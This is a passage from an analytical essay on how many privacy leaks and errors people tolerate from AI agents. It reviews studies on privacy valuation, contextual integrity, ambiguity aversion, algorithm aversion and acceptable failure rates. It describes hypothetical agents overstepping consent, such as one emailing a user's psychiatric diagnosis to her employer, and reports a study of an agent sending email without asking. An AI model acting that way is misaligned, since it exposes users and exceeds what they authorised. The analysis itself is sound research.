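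When waiting was free, 22% waited. When waiting reduced the value of the vouchers by $1, 14% waited, but the drop was not statistically significant. When choosing immediately cost $1, 61% waited. Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty is therefore the main reason for their behaviour.

I find this evidence weaker than the jump from 22% to 61% makes it seem. In the group where 61% waited, waiting also paid $1 more, so a person who cared only about money would have waited too. A more informative comparison is between the 12 of 120 people who gave up $1 to commit to privacy early and the 17 of 118 who gave up $1 to keep their options open. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. And when more information was free, 78% of participants decided without it.

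### Paying for privacy and selling it

How much people value their privacy depends on what they start with, even when the data, the recipient and the price are fixed. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein showed this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), using 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Each woman received a gift card for answering a short survey. One type of card held $10, and nobody would link her name to her purchases. The other held $12, but the researchers would be able to make that link.

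Some participants received the anonymous $10 card and could exchange it for the $12 card, in effect selling their purchase data for $2. Of these, 52.1% kept the anonymous card. Others received the $12 card and could exchange it for the anonymous one, in effect paying $2 to protect the same data. Only 9.7% did. Both groups chose between the same two cards, so a person with a settled view of what her data was worth would have chosen the same card in either group.

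Two more groups started with neither card and chose one. The anonymous card was chosen by 42.2% of those who read about it first and 26.7% of those who read about it second, although this difference was only marginally significant. In another group, the anonymous card was also worth more, and 95.7% chose it, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

*Willingness to accept* is the least a person would take to give something up, and *willingness to pay* is the most she would spend to get it. Assuming that each participant valued her data at either $0 or $2, Acquisti and colleagues estimated an average value of $1.04 among those who could sell their privacy and $0.19 among those who could buy it. The ratio between the two is 5.47, compared with an average of 2.92 for ordinary private goods. The usual explanation for such gaps is loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more heavily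 than equal gains.

The tolerance threshold depends on which of the two measures is used. Suppose Maya would pay $20,000 to prevent the leak of her journal page. If the ratio of 5.47 held for her, which is a big extrapolation from a $2 choice, she would demand about $109,000 to accept the leak. Her break-even rate would then fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 55,000. Much of this change is not specific to privacy, since the ratio for ordinary goods would already lower the rate to about 1 in 29,000. Privacy accounts for the remaining factor of just under two.

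A leak takes away privacy Maya already has, which is a reason to use the larger figure for L. But asking her in a survey how much extra she would pay for a safer agent would measure the smaller figure and make her look more lenient. Her starting point can also shift without her noticing. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy value it less and become more willing to sell it, which leaves them with even less. If Maya's agent has had access to her whole inbox since she installed it, she may come to see protection as an extra she would have to pay for.

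### Why consent to one disclosure doesn't cover the next

The gift-card experiment treats privacy as something a person can sell, but selling information to one buyer does not make it public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum bases her theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, on this point. Nissenbaum (2004) writes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that gathering and sharing information should be appropriate to the context and follow that context's norms for distributing it. Nissenbaum (2013) describes these norms by the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality.

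Suppose Maya tells a new doctor by email that she has been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. A week later she asks her agent to tell her employer that she will be away on Thursday morning. The agent finds the appointment and the email, and sends her employer a full explanation that includes the diagnosis.

| | Maya's email to her doctor | The agent's email to her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maya | Her agent |
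| Recipient | Her doctor | Her employer |
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
| Information | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | No condition she agreed to |

Maya told a doctor in confidence in order to get treatment, and she consented only to that flow of information. A theory that equated privacy with secrecy would have trouble explaining what went wrong, because both emails contain the same information about Maya and she had already told someone. The privacy calculus also implies that her decision to tell the doctor didn't extend to her employer. Before writing to the doctor, Maya weighed the benefit of treatment against the risk that the doctor would be indiscreet. She didn't consider how her employer would react, and telling her employer brings her no treatment.

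The norms can be fine-grained. Zimmer (2005) points out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that a physician might share a patient's symptoms or family history with another doctor to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Similarly, Maya's agent could have explained her absence by telling her employer that she had a medical appointment, without revealing the diagnosis.

When Maya installed the agent, she couldn't have foreseen every combination of old message and new recipient, so giving it access to her inbox and telling it to write to her employer may not count as consent to every disclosure. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that online consent in general wrongly assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree.

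Contextual integrity also helps explain apparently inconsistent answers from chatbot users. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues surveyed 422 people for *AI is from the devil* and found that users often share information about their health, lifestyle and opinions with chatbots, but rarely account credentials. Yet half of the users said they would be willing to stop for privacy reasons, such as a data leak. Users can accept a chatbot receiving their symptoms but object to anyone else receiving them.

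The theory identifies which disclosures are wrong but not how much harm they do. If the agent sent the diagnosis to Maya's sister, that might also break a norm but harm Maya far less. To test whether the broken norm itself makes people stricter, an experimenter could describe two ways for an employer to learn of a diagnosis, with the same effect on the employee's career. In one, an agent correctly files a medical form that the law requires. In the other, it adds the diagnosis to an email about a morning off. If people set the same limit for both, the broken norm doesn't make them stricter.

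### When the probability is unknown

Even if Maya had a firm value for L, she would still need p. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

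No single set of probabilities justifies both choices. Let b be the probability of drawing a black ball. The probability of red is 1/3, so someone who prefers to bet on red must think b is less than 1/3. The probability of "black or yellow" is 2/3 and that of "red or yellow" is 1 − b, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think 2/3 is greater than 1 − b, which means b is more than 1/3. In each case, people have chosen the bet with known odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

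Maya's agent is like the urn. Suppose she thinks it leaks either once in a million messages or once in a thousand, depending on how well its developers built it. If she is 95% sure that the lower rate is right, the average rate is about 1 in 20,000, which is within her limit of 1 in 10,000. If she is only 80% sure, the average is about 1 in 5,000, which is twice her limit. She has no evidence favouring 95% over 80%, so she can't calculate whether the agent is within her limit. If she is averse to ambiguity, she may judge the agent by the higher rate and refuse it even at 95%.

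Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) argue in *Uncertainty, Ambiguity and Privacy* that this kind of ambiguity matters in privacy decisions generally, but its effect isn't obvious. Cofone argues that people disclose so much because they don't know the risks, and a vague future harm weighs little against an immediate inconvenience. But ambiguity aversion implies that not knowing the risks should make people refuse to disclose.

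Both could be true in different situations. Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that people's dislike of ambiguous bets largely disappeared when they considered an ambiguous bet alone instead of comparing it with a clear one. A person who clicks through an app's terms has no clearer risk to compare with the app's. Maya can compare her agent with writing her own email, whose risks feel familiar even if she has never measured them, so ambiguity may make her stricter about the agent than about the app. This is a conjecture, but an experiment could test it by asking some people to judge the agent alone and others to judge it alongside writing their own email.

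Some people would rather not know how often agents leak data, so publishing leak rates may not be enough. In *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, Svirsky (2022) offered people two ways to take a survey on their health and finances. They could answer anonymously for a bonus of 2 cents, or log in with Facebook for 52 cents, which let the researcher see their name, profile picture and email address. When participants saw this trade-off plainly, 64% gave up the extra 50 cents to stay anonymous.

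Other participants saw the two bonuses but had to click a button to see which one required giving up their anonymity. There was an even chance that it was the larger one. Clicking was free and the answer appeared instantly, but only 42% clicked. Among those for whom the larger bonus did mean logging in, only 40% stayed anonymous. Laziness doesn't fully explain the low click rate, because 66% of participants clicked when the button concealed a second sum of money instead of a privacy setting.

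Svirsky (2018), an earlier version of the study, covers three rounds of the experiment. The first happened to take place a few weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which news reports revealed that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Svirsky ran the second at the height of the scandal and the third a month later. People avoided the information less than before, but their privacy preferences hadn't changed. If users become stricter about agents after a widely reported leak, they may be thinking about a risk they had preferred to ignore rather than valuing their privacy more.

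### What users would pay for a more private assistant

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) puts dollar values on what AI companies do with their users' conversations. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's provider trained its models on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

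Zou argues that knowledge predicts protective behaviour better than concern does. People who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, than those who didn't. Each point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more tools. But the least and most concerned users are four points apart, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.67 tools, so concern matters more than comparing 0.34 with 0.17 suggests. Some users may also have learned the policy while looking for the tools.

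In the choice experiment, each participant made six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in their monthly price and in three other respects: whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company used them to train its model, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou modelled the appeal of a plan as

U = β₁(review) + β₂(training) + β₃(sponsored content) + β₄(price) + a random term

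where each β measures how much a feature changes the plan's appeal. Dividing the β for human review by the β for price gives the monthly discount that would make up for human review.

| Feature | Value of avoiding it, per month |
|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

Users valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for the least sensitive tasks and $15.24 for the most sensitive. The value of avoiding training on their data rose from $2.42 to $4.35, while the value of avoiding sponsored content stayed about the same. This supports Solove's view that people judge particular disclosures. It also fits contextual integrity, since users care a great deal about who receives their words.

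The ranking of these amounts is more reliable than the amounts themselves. Participants chose between hypothetical plans and paid nothing. Judging by the gift card results, the amounts might also have been larger if participants had been asked what they would accept in return for less privacy. Zou's estimates also exclude choices in which a participant rejected both plans. These may well include refusals by the strictest users, who matter most for finding a limit on leaks.

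The larger difficulty is that the experiment measures how much people value a privacy policy, not how much they would lose from a single disclosure. If Maya would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out, and they would otherwise have read one of her conversations a month, she values avoiding each reading at $11.20. If they would have read a hundred, she values avoiding each at about 11 cents. The choices didn't specify how many conversations reviewers would read, so the result can't be converted into a loss per disclosure, let alone a tolerable failure probability. A reviewer is also probably a stranger who will never meet her, whereas a leak by her agent could send the same words to her landlord or employer.

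## How many errors people say they accept from machines

Zou's experiment put prices on privacy policies, but other researchers have asked people directly what failure rate they would accept. Their studies concern wrong decisions, car crashes and misread X-rays rather than leaks, so Maya can't use them to set the limit for her journal. The studies can still show whether people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans, and how far to trust the number a person gives.

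### Errors out of 100

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. The first questions were about the Schufa, a credit agency whose scores help German landlords and lenders choose tenants and borrowers. Respondents estimated how many of 100 insolvent people the Schufa would mistakenly rate as solvent, then gave the highest number of such mistakes they would accept. They answered the same two questions about solvent people rated as insolvent. Similar questions followed about predicting whether an applicant suits a job, whether an offender will commit another crime, and whether an insured person lives healthily.

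Respondents estimated on average that about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong, but said they would accept errors in only 5% to 7%. The gap between the estimated and accepted error rates was 14 percentage points for credit scoring, 16 or 17 for job suitability and health, and 18 to 21 for reoffending.

For the last three topics, half the respondents answered about computer programs and half about human experts, such as personnel managers. People accepted somewhat fewer errors from programs that judged job applicants, but there was no consistent difference between programs and humans across topics. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms.

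These respondents' answers look more like targets than tolerance thresholds. If they were thresholds, someone who expects 25 errors in 100 from an algorithm and accepts six would be rejecting the algorithm. By the same reasoning, the respondents would also be rejecting the human experts, leaving nobody to make the decision. The business school Chicago Booth reports a similar pattern in research by Berkeley Dietvorst, a psychologist who works there. People considering an algorithm ask whether it will meet a performance goal, although it is more reasonable to ask whether it would do better than human judgement.

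About 21 in 1,000 people default on credit within a year. Rebitschek and his co-authors calculated that the average respondent would let the Schufa miss one of those 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. The Schufa would then flag 78 people, of whom only 20 would default. Respondents may not have noticed that, with so few defaulters, a 6% error rate means about three in four of the people flagged are flagged wrongly.

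Maya's limit has the same problem. Suppose only one in 100 of her agent's messages uses private material. A limit of one leak in 10,000 messages then allows one leak in every 100 messages that could leak anything. She might accept the first rate but be appalled by the second, so anyone who asks for her limit has to specify which messages count.

### Stricter limits for cars and X-rays

Surveys about self-driving cars do find a double standard. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) presented descriptions of traffic risk to 499 people, a convenience sample from Tianjin, China (*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent*, 2018). Half judged human-driven cars and half judged self-driving ones. Each description gave the risk as one death per a given number of kilometres or people, and respondents chose between "never accept",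 "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

The researchers worked out how the share of people who accepted a risk changed with its size, so nobody had to name a number. They then compared the risks at which equal shares of people accepted self-driving and human-driven cars, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe.

The absolute limits are harder to believe than this ratio. Half the respondents accepted self-driving cars only at a death rate of roughly 1 in 2 million people, 350 times lower than the current global rate of 17.4 per 100,000. If the ratio of between four and five holds at that point, half would accept human driving only at a rate 70 to 90 times lower than the current one, yet people drive at the current rate. The ratio may be more reliable because the same exaggeration affects both of the limits used to calculate it.

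Liu warned in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that a single survey was not conclusive. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, then found the same ratio in China and South Korea. When they described self-driving and human-driven cars as equally safe, people still accepted less risk from the self-driving ones. Lower trust explained this difference and stronger negative feelings did not, but both helped explain why people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car. Similarly, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread predicted how risky an activity seemed but not how much risk people accepted.

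Distrust of published error rates can lead people to state a stricter limit even if they hold no double standard. If Maya suspects that an agent leaks five times as often as its developer admits, she should demand a published rate one-fifth of the rate she would tolerate. An experimenter could check this by showing people a published rate and asking what they think the true rate is.

How safe Americans want self-driving cars to be also depends on how well they think they drive themselves. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 people how safe a self-driving ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it, on a scale from 0% (as many accidents as the average human driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer than average. The median participant also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone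 drove the way they did. To someone who believes this, a car that is 10% safer than average seems more dangerous than driving themselves. Maya could likewise misjudge an agent as more error-prone than she is if she overestimates how carefully she addresses her own email.

Overconfidence explains only part of the strictness. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own abilities. These participants placed their own driving at about the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall significantly.

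Radiology staff also said they would accept fewer mistakes from AI than from humans at a Copenhagen hospital where a new AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled the staff by smartphone at a morning conference. They asked how often human readers may make mistakes on such X-rays, and then "How often may AI models make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis?" The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

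The poll is small, and the researchers left out a forty-fifth person, who accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. In an earlier test, the algorithm's error rate was 13%, which is about the same as the 10% to 14% of human readers in a research setting but nearly twice what staff would accept from it.

The hospital staff answered about humans and AI one after the other, which may have encouraged them to give different numbers, whereas each German respondent answered about either humans or AI. This difference in survey design can't explain the results for cars, because those participants also judged only one kind of driver. The stakes may matter more, since a passenger risks their own life, while most of the errors in the German survey would harm somebody else.

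People also have reasons to want machines to be more accurate than humans. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were far more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI system that did, because they felt that to err is human. Two of them added that an AI system's mistakes could be systematic and so affect many patients, while one radiologist might miss a few cases in a day. The risk of systematic mistakes is a good reason for a regulator to be stricter with machines, but a weaker one for Maya, because her own chance of a leak is the same whether or not the fault affects a million other users.

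The preference for humans can nearly disappear when people weigh several features of a service together. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and a second check of the result. It mattered little to them whether a human or an AI system made the decision, and it hardly mattered which of the two checked it.

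### What a visible mistake does

Surveys record the limits people set in advance, but people revise those limits when they see a machine fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their first study, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done from their application data. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and the true results. Some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

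The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, while their own forecasts would have earned them $1.38. Yet those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Watching a human make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

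Algorithm aversion could make users stricter about agents in general, but it doesn't explain why they would be especially strict about leaks. Maya sees her agent get a date wrong every week. If seeing a machine fail were enough to make her stop using it, she would have disconnected the agent long before it sent the journal page.

Recent experiments suggest that algorithm aversion depends heavily on the situation. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to judge answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour answers attributed to human economists over those attributed to chatbots. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that participants rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, both in the general public and at the US military academy at West Point. It calls these rejections algorithm aversion, but a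 rejection rate alone doesn't show that people would have trusted a human more.

How seriously people take an error also depends on whether they think a human or a machine normally does the job. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) described a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants who had read that humans usually did this job rated the seriousness of the algorithm's failure at 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the officer's at 4.23. When participants had read that algorithms usually did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap fell from 0.78 points to 0.31. If agents become the ordinary way to answer email, any double standard against them may shrink in the same way.

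*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants avoided an algorithm more after seeing such errors than after seeing equally large errors that were harder to spot. In the two experiments that also tested reactions to a person, participants avoided the person in much the same way. A replication of an influential earlier study suggested that blatant mistakes contribute to algorithm aversion there too.

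The journal page in her landlord's inbox is an obvious mistake once Maya finds out about it. To separate the effect of obviousness from concern for privacy, an experimenter could compare the leak with an equally obvious and serious error that reveals nothing, such as accidentally cancelling her lease. If Maya would tolerate both equally often, the obviousness and seriousness of the failure would be enough to explain her limit.

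### Why the first unit of error hurts most

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found across nine studies with 4,820 participants that each additional unit of error in a forecast bothers people less than the one before. Going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by one degree bothers them more than going from ten degrees off to eleven. They offer this as an explanation for why people might reject algorithms even if they don't dislike machines.

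Suppose the displeasure caused by an error of size e is √e. A forecaster who is always off by 4 causes displeasure of 2 each time. Another is exactly right half the time and off by 10 otherwise, so the average displeasure is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. People with this preference choose the second forecaster, although its average error is 5 instead of 4. They therefore choose humans who are occasionally perfect over algorithms that reliably come close, especially when the outcome is hard to predict.

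*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies in which people cared more about being exactly right than about keeping their average error small. This may be because people remember forecasts in rough categories, such as right, almost right and wrong. They may then remember a date that was off by a week as no worse than one that was off by three days.

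"First unit" here means the size of a single error, not the first failure in a series. In this theory, displeasure depends on the size of each error, so a user who averages displeasure over many messages should mind two equally large leaks exactly twice as much as one. The theory therefore gives no reason to set an especially strict limit on how often leaks happen.

The square-root formula may be more useful for judging how much each leak reveals. If people react to leaked pages as they do to forecasting errors, which nobody has shown, halving the length of every leak would reduce displeasure by only 29%, while halving the number of leaks would reduce it by 50%. Maya would care more about whether the agent sent anything from her journal than about whether it sent one page or three.

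### Accuracy at work and in personal life

How many errors people accept may also depend on whether they use a tool for work or in their personal life. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) asked people to rate how important it is that the AI tools they use provide accurate information, once for work and once for personal life. Of the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% chose "extremely important" for work and 8.8% for personal life. The shares who chose either "very important" or "extremely important" were 67.0% for work and 32.9% for personal life.

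Within this group, 29 people gave the top rating only to work, and three gave it only to personal life. However, the survey had 300 respondents, and the paper's figures for missing answers are inconsistent. It reports that 14.0% of respondents lacked an answer about work and 14.3% lacked one about personal life. At most 28.3%, or 85 people, could then have lacked at least one answer, but the analysis leaves out 130. If the people left out differ from those included, the true gap between work and personal life could be larger or smaller.

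Besanson and Todeschini count an output as accurate if it comes close enough to what the user wanted, where how close is enough depends on the stakes and on how hard a mistake is to fix. They added this definition afterwards, and respondents never saw it. Under this definition, an accurate output is one that falls within the user's tolerance, so a rating of how important accuracy is doesn't measure how wide that tolerance is. Two people could both call accuracy "extremely important" even if one accepts an error in every 20 answers and the other accepts only one in every 1,000.

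The break-even rule can explain why people might be more lenient at home. People who gain more from a tool should tolerate more failures, as long as each failure does the same harm, and 34.1% said losing their AI tools would significantly affect their personal life, compared with 15.3% for work. These answers don't show that users are lenient about personal data. The survey dates from September 2024 and asked about accuracy, and an agent can violate privacy without making an accuracy error, for example by sending Maya's landlord an exact copy of her journal.

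### Asking about one failure in 10,000

None of these studies asked people to state a limit as small as Maya's break-even limit of 1 in 10,000. In the German survey, the smallest whole-number answer above zero was 1 in 100, so Maya would have had to choose between zero and a limit 100 times too lenient. An average can also hide how many people want a very low limit. If 90 respondents answer 1 and ten answer 50, the average is 5.9, which is within the range that Rebitschek and his co-authors found, even though nine in ten respondents chose the strictest limit above zero.

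The order of the questions may also have mattered. German respondents always estimated the actual number of errors first, and those who gave higher estimates also accepted more errors. They may have been realistic about what anyone can achieve, or used their estimate as a starting point and adjusted it downwards. Asking half of them for the acceptable number first would have helped distinguish these explanations.

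Sliders have a similar limit. On Shariff's slider, 99% safer meant one accident for every 100 that average drivers have, and the only stricter setting was no accidents. Shariff and his co-authors suspect that many participants misread the percentage of accidents avoided as a ranking among drivers. The instructions for their second survey give the risk of a car 10% safer than a driver with a 1 in 600 lifetime chance of dying as 1 in 660, when the correct figure is about 1 in 667. The error is trivial, but if specialists can make mistakes when converting small risks, survey respondents probably do too.

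People find it easier to accept or reject a stated risk, as Liu's respondents did, than to come up with one themselves. Acceptance rose as the risk fell, even when the risks were very small. But people can rank a series of risks correctly without any sense of what each would mean in their own lives. The range of risks they see may then influence the highest risk they accept.

Asking Maya for her limit in two forms can help show whether her answer means anything. She might say she would accept one leak in 1,000 actions, and also one leak every ten years. At 20 actions a day, the first limit allows about seven leaks a year, and the second works out to one leak in 73,000 actions. These answers differ by a factor of 73, so neither could serve as a reliability target. If they roughly agreed, they would be more believable. She may find the yearly form easier, because she can imagine a leak every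 ten years but has probably never counted 10,000 messages.

Even a consistent answer can be too strict, because people don't have to act on a hypothetical limit. Suppose Maya says in a survey that she would accept only one leak in a million messages, and the best available agent leaks once in 20,000. By her own valuations, each message that agent handles brings her $2 of help and $1 of expected loss, so keeping to her limit would lose her about $7,300 a year. She loses nothing by stating it in the survey, and a strict answer lets her express how much she cares about her privacy.

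People seem more lenient about errors when they have something to gain. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), participants who had watched an AI tool fail in half of its demonstrations still bid $0.21 on average for a chance to win $0.50 with it. They could lose only the price they had paid, so the result doesn't show that they would accept frequent leaks.

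With cars, a strict limit also harms other people. Shariff and his co-authors cite a study by the research organisation RAND, which estimated that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The slider question did not include the deaths expected from waiting, so participants who insisted on a nearly perfect car may have been unaware of them.

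## Experiments on data leaks and unauthorised actions

People who answer a survey about leaks lose nothing by being strict. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), however, participants who refused to risk a leak earned less money on average. In other studies, participants used an agent or judged messages an agent had written. They objected when an agent acted without asking, but often missed private details in messages they had just read.

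### A leak that costs 60 cents

Erlei and colleagues had 610 people shop in a simulated online store. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or let an AI system personalise the basket, making it worth 35 coins. To personalise it, the system needed three facts about the participant, which might then leak to an algorithm that priced their next purchase. A leak raised that price by 30 coins, or 60 cents.

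In the break-even rule, v is 15 coins, s is zero and L is 30 coins. Someone who cared only about average earnings should therefore accept any leak probability up to 15/30, or 50%. Half the participants learned that the probability was 30%. At that probability, personalisation is worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket. The other half learned only that the probability lay between 10% and 50%. Even at 50%, personalisation is worth 20 coins on average, the same as the standard basket, so they had no financial reason to refuse it unless they disliked risk.

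One group of participants had to submit their gender, age and income range, which the researchers called sensitive data. A second group submitted preference data, which described their patience, attitude to risk and generosity. A third group submitted the sensitive data but, instead of a possible leak, faced a lottery with the same odds of a 30-coin surcharge. Everyone who chose personalisation gave up data and risked the same sum, so if the first group was more reluctant than the third, the idea of a leak had to be the reason.

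| Threat | Chose personalisation, probability known to be 30% | Chose personalisation, probability between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preference data | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of sensitive data | About 50% | 34% |

With a known probability, people were as willing to risk a leak as a surcharge. About half had a tolerance threshold below 30%, lower than the 50% implied by the payoffs, but people were just as cautious in the lottery. If they had counted a leak as twice as bad as a surcharge of the same size, L would have been 60 coins and the break-even probability 25%, so even risk-neutral people should have refused, which did not happen. A smaller effect is possible, because with about 100 people in each group the margin of error on a difference is about 14 percentage points.

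When the probability was vague, significantly fewer people risked a leak than risked the surcharge. Ordinary ambiguity aversion doesn't explain this, since people were no less willing to enter the lottery when its odds were vague. The gap between the two kinds of data could be due to chance.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds make people pessimistic. For example, suppose someone would pay 3 coins to avoid the unpleasantness of a possible leak, apart from any financial loss. If the chance of a leak is known to be 30%, personalisation is worth 6 coins more than the standard basket, so this person accepts it. If a vague range leads the same person to expect a 50% chance, personalisation has no financial advantage, so they decline it to avoid the unpleasantness.

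But general pessimism should have put cautious people off the lottery too. The explanation works only if people assume the worst about leaks and not about lotteries. Alternatively, they may dislike not knowing the odds of a leak, whatever they guess those odds to be. Participants who were given vague odds also estimated the probability on a slider. If pessimism about leaks is the reason, people who faced a leak should have given higher estimates than people who faced the lottery.

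The separate results also make it seem more certain than it is that vague odds reduce acceptance more for data leaks than for the lottery. If exactly half of each group accepted the known risk, vague odds lowered acceptance by 16 percentage points for sensitive data and raised it by 6 points for the lottery. The difference between these changes is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 20. For preference data, the difference from the lottery is 14 points, which is within the margin. The evidence is therefore moderate for sensitive data and weak for preference data.

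### Feelings of betrayal and bids for safety

At the end of the experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly a leak or surcharge would make them feel that their trust had been violated, that they had been betrayed and that they had made a mistake. The combined rating averaged about 2.8 for the surcharge, 3.9 for a leak of preference data and 3.7 for a leak of sensitive data. Participants who had chosen personalisation gave ratings about 0.7 points lower than those who had refused it.

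These ratings fit betrayal aversion, but they were about the same whether the odds were known or vague. With known odds, people felt more betrayed by a leak than by a surcharge, yet risked each equally often. So feeling betrayed does not by itself imply a stricter limit. People also gave the ratings after choosing, so those who had refused personalisation may have described a leak as a betrayal partly to justify their refusal.

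Participants could also bid up to 30 coins for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round of shopping. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price for the label. Bidding more than the label is worth is a mistake, because it only adds purchases at prices above that value. The label can't be worth more than 15 coins, since anyone can avoid a leak without it by giving up the extra 15 coins that personalisation brings. For someone who would choose personalisation anyway and cares only about average earnings, the label is worth 9 coins, because it removes a 30% risk of losing 30 coins.

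People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, and people who had refused it bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues take this as evidence of strong demand for transparency. However, bids were about as high in the lottery groups, where a successful bid removed the surcharge instead of a leak. The overbidding therefore seems to reflect a preference for certainty, like that of the parents who paid a large premium to eliminate insecticide poisonings. Some people may also have bid near 15 coins because it was the middle of the permitted range.

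People's responses to a leak are better evidence that they cared about privacy. Before the label was sold, participants learned whether their data had leaked and could change their bids. A leak led people to raise their bids by 3.65 coins for preference data and 2.86 for sensitive data. People who had lost the lottery did not raise theirs.

People whose data had leaked also had about six times the odds of other participants of choosing personalisation in the second round. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people may have become used to leaks or resigned to them. But only people who had chosen personalisation in the first round could have a leak, and the comparison group includes everyone who had refused it. People who like personalisation will tend to choose it both times, so the relevant comparison is with people who chose it in the first round and had no leak.

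Maya's situation differs from this experiment in ways that could make her much stricter. The 30% leak probability is 3,000 times her break-even rate of 1 in 10,000. Under the formula from prospect theory, people weigh a 30% chance of a loss as if it were about 33%, but a 1 in 10,000 chance as if it were 17 times larger. The loss was only 60 cents, and the leaked facts went to a pricing algorithm rather than to anyone the participant knew. Erlei and colleagues expect stronger reactions when other people can see the data. The AI system also only recommended products, so participants never experienced an agent disclosing something while acting in their name.

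### An email sent without asking

In *Assistant or Actor?*, twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech had OpenClaw act on their behalf. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can search files, send messages and run commands on the user's computer. Each student completed the same five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on measures including its success, their trust in it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

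| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

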